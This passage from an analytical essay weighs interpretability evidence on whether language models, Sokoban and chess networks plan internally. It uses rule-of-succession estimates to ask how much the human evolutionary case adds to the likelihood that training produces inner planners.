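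Work on open models in 2026 has given mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a strict test, under which a model plans only if something inside it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it to fit. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest could continue with "an" because it was already representing "accountant", while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the activity for the planned word made the larger models worse at choosing "an".

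In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models often identified the rhyme in advance but seldom wrote towards it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched the intended rhyme and let a model write a new line, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from that line than from the original one. They think the models have piecemeal planning abilities, with different mechanisms for different tasks, and that these abilities improve with model size.

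Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme often, in up to 63 percent of samples. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three of the largest models plan at the line break.

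*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It counts a rhyme as planned only if the words before it help lead to it, and it shows that researchers can change the rhyme by steering the model. But Ma and Rui point out that in most of these models, steering worked at the last word of the first line. Steering there might only change the sound to be rhymed, which the model could match without having already chosen a word.

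The clearest negative result comes from Jacopin, who tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing a model's entire internal state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but doesn't refute it, since these models are far smaller than Claude.

### How many trials are these?

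The papers far outnumber the independent trials. All three Sokoban studies used the same network design and puzzle collection, and the 2025 study of the weights analyzed the network its authors had trained for the 2024 study. Bush and colleagues did, however, find some evidence of planning in a different kind of network, and in another game, Mini PacMan. All three chess studies examined Leela. The language models come from several companies, but they share a basic design and probably much of their training text.

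A cautious count therefore gives three groups of related trials: Sokoban, chess and language models. The Sokoban networks are the best evidence of the three that selection can produce a planner by itself, because they had no planner to imitate, whereas the chess network Leela learned from a search program and language models learned from people.

Researchers also tended to look where they expected planning. Sokoban is a standard test of planning, and the network trained on it already behaved as if it planned. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500, partly by discarding any that a weaker network could solve, to find positions likely to need look-ahead. This is a sensible way to test whether the chess network Leela can look ahead, but it can't show how often Leela does so. On the funding site Manifund, the researchers who wrote *What's the plan?* described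 their goal as providing evidence to show that language models plan.

There are exceptions. Anthropic says its team had guessed that Claude wrote its rhymes word by word without much forethought, but they found that it planned. The negative results of 2026 also show that researchers publish failures. Still, few people would study a spam filter to see if it plans.

We can correct for this the same way we correct for choosing lineages by brain size. Suppose researchers found planners in six of ten networks, but were five times as likely to examine a network that plans as one that does not. Dividing the observed odds of 6 to 4 by five gives a true rate of about 23 percent, rather than 60 percent.

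### The combined estimate

Suppose that researchers had examined ten independent training setups, chosen without regard to whether they would produce planners, and had found planners in six. These numbers are invented, because nobody has such a count. With a uniform prior, the rule of succession gives

(6 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 7/12, or 58 percent

If evidence from evolution transfers fully to training, the human case adds one success and one trial:

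(7 + 1)/(11 + 2) = 8/13, or 62 percent

The human case now adds 3 points. Before anyone had examined a network, it added 17. In general, one more success raises the estimate by

(1 − current estimate) ÷ (s + n + 1)

where s is the strength of the prior and n is the number of trials already counted. Going from no trials to ten makes the denominator much larger, so any single case matters less, however interesting it is.

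At full transfer, the results for the uniform prior and the three 1 percent priors are:

| Prior | Ten networks only | With the human case | Points it adds | Points it added before any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58% | 62% | 3 | 17 |
| 1 percent, strength 1 | 55% | 58% | 4 | 49 |
| 1 percent, strength 10 | 31% | 34% | 3 | 9 |
| 1 percent, strength 100 | 6% | 7% | 1 | 1 |

The second row changes most, with the effect of the human case falling from 49 points to 4. The person in the last row still disagrees with everyone else and would need evidence from far more than ten networks to change their mind.

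Assuming full transfer is also generous. If the transfer weight starts at 0.2, the human case raises the uniform-prior estimate only from 58.3 to 59.1 percent. This includes a small increase in the weight, to about 0.23, because finding planners in most of the networks fits slightly better with evolution and training sharing a rate.

The human case matters somewhat more if the networks are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, ten setups provide only about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. The human case then adds about 9 points at full transfer, or 2 with a transfer weight that starts at 0.2. Since the studies fall into about three groups, this calculation may describe our position better than the one with ten independent trials.

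The estimate depends more on what researchers count as planning than on any of this. If only two of the six networks counted as planners compared alternative plans, and the other four merely represented a future move or word, the estimate from networks would fall from 58 to 25 percent. This 33-point drop is about ten times what the human case adds at full transfer.

### Were any of these networks selected as broadly as humans?

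The best reply in favor of the human case is that no network studied as closely as the Sokoban network was selected as broadly as humans were. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators, raise children and deal with each other, while the Sokoban network only had to push boxes. We want to know how often selection for general competence produces inner planners, so a network trained on one game may not belong in the count. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

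If we left out all ten networks for this reason, the human case would again add 17 points at full transfer, or about 3 with a transfer weight of 0.2. But that seems too strict. In the toy model from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, search helps more as situations become more varied. If that is right, finding a planner in a network trained on one game should raise our estimate of how likely planners are in networks trained on many. However, a lack of foresight does unusual harm in Sokoban, so training on it may produce planners more readily than training on a broader mix of tasks would.

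The reply is weaker against language models, whose training text covers nearly every subject. Even so, pre-training may put little pressure on them to plan. Hanna and Ameisen note that during pre-training, a model receives the correct next word whatever it predicted, so a bad start doesn't affect the text it continues from. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure, because poor planning then affects the rest of that output.

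Today's agents get both kinds of training, with reinforcement learning on many types of task. They come much closer to broad selection than a Sokoban network does, so human evolution is no longer the only place to look for its effects. This undermines the reply in principle, but not yet in practice, because researchers have not established how these agents work internally. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unresolved whether modern agents internally optimize a goal. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) followed language-model agents through multi-turn tasks, but measured how they used their layers, not whether they compared plans.

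Agents may also do much of their planning in writing. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of hidden planning, avoided reinforcement learning because it typically lets models reason in intermediate tokens, which makes it hard to force them to plan internally. An agent that writes down three ways to fix a program, considers what each would break and picks one is searching through plans in writing. It would still count as an inner planner if the writing determined its choice, since the definition requires only that the system do the searching itself. Researchers could test whether the writing determined the choice by editing the written plan, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban routes.

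One broadly trained agent, examined as thoroughly as the Sokoban network, would be stronger evidence than human evolution. With a uniform prior and no other networks counted, the estimate would rise from 50 percent to 67 percent if the agent planned, or fall to 33 percent if it did not. Adding the human case, with a transfer weight that starts at 0.2, would then raise either figure by only about 2 percentage points.
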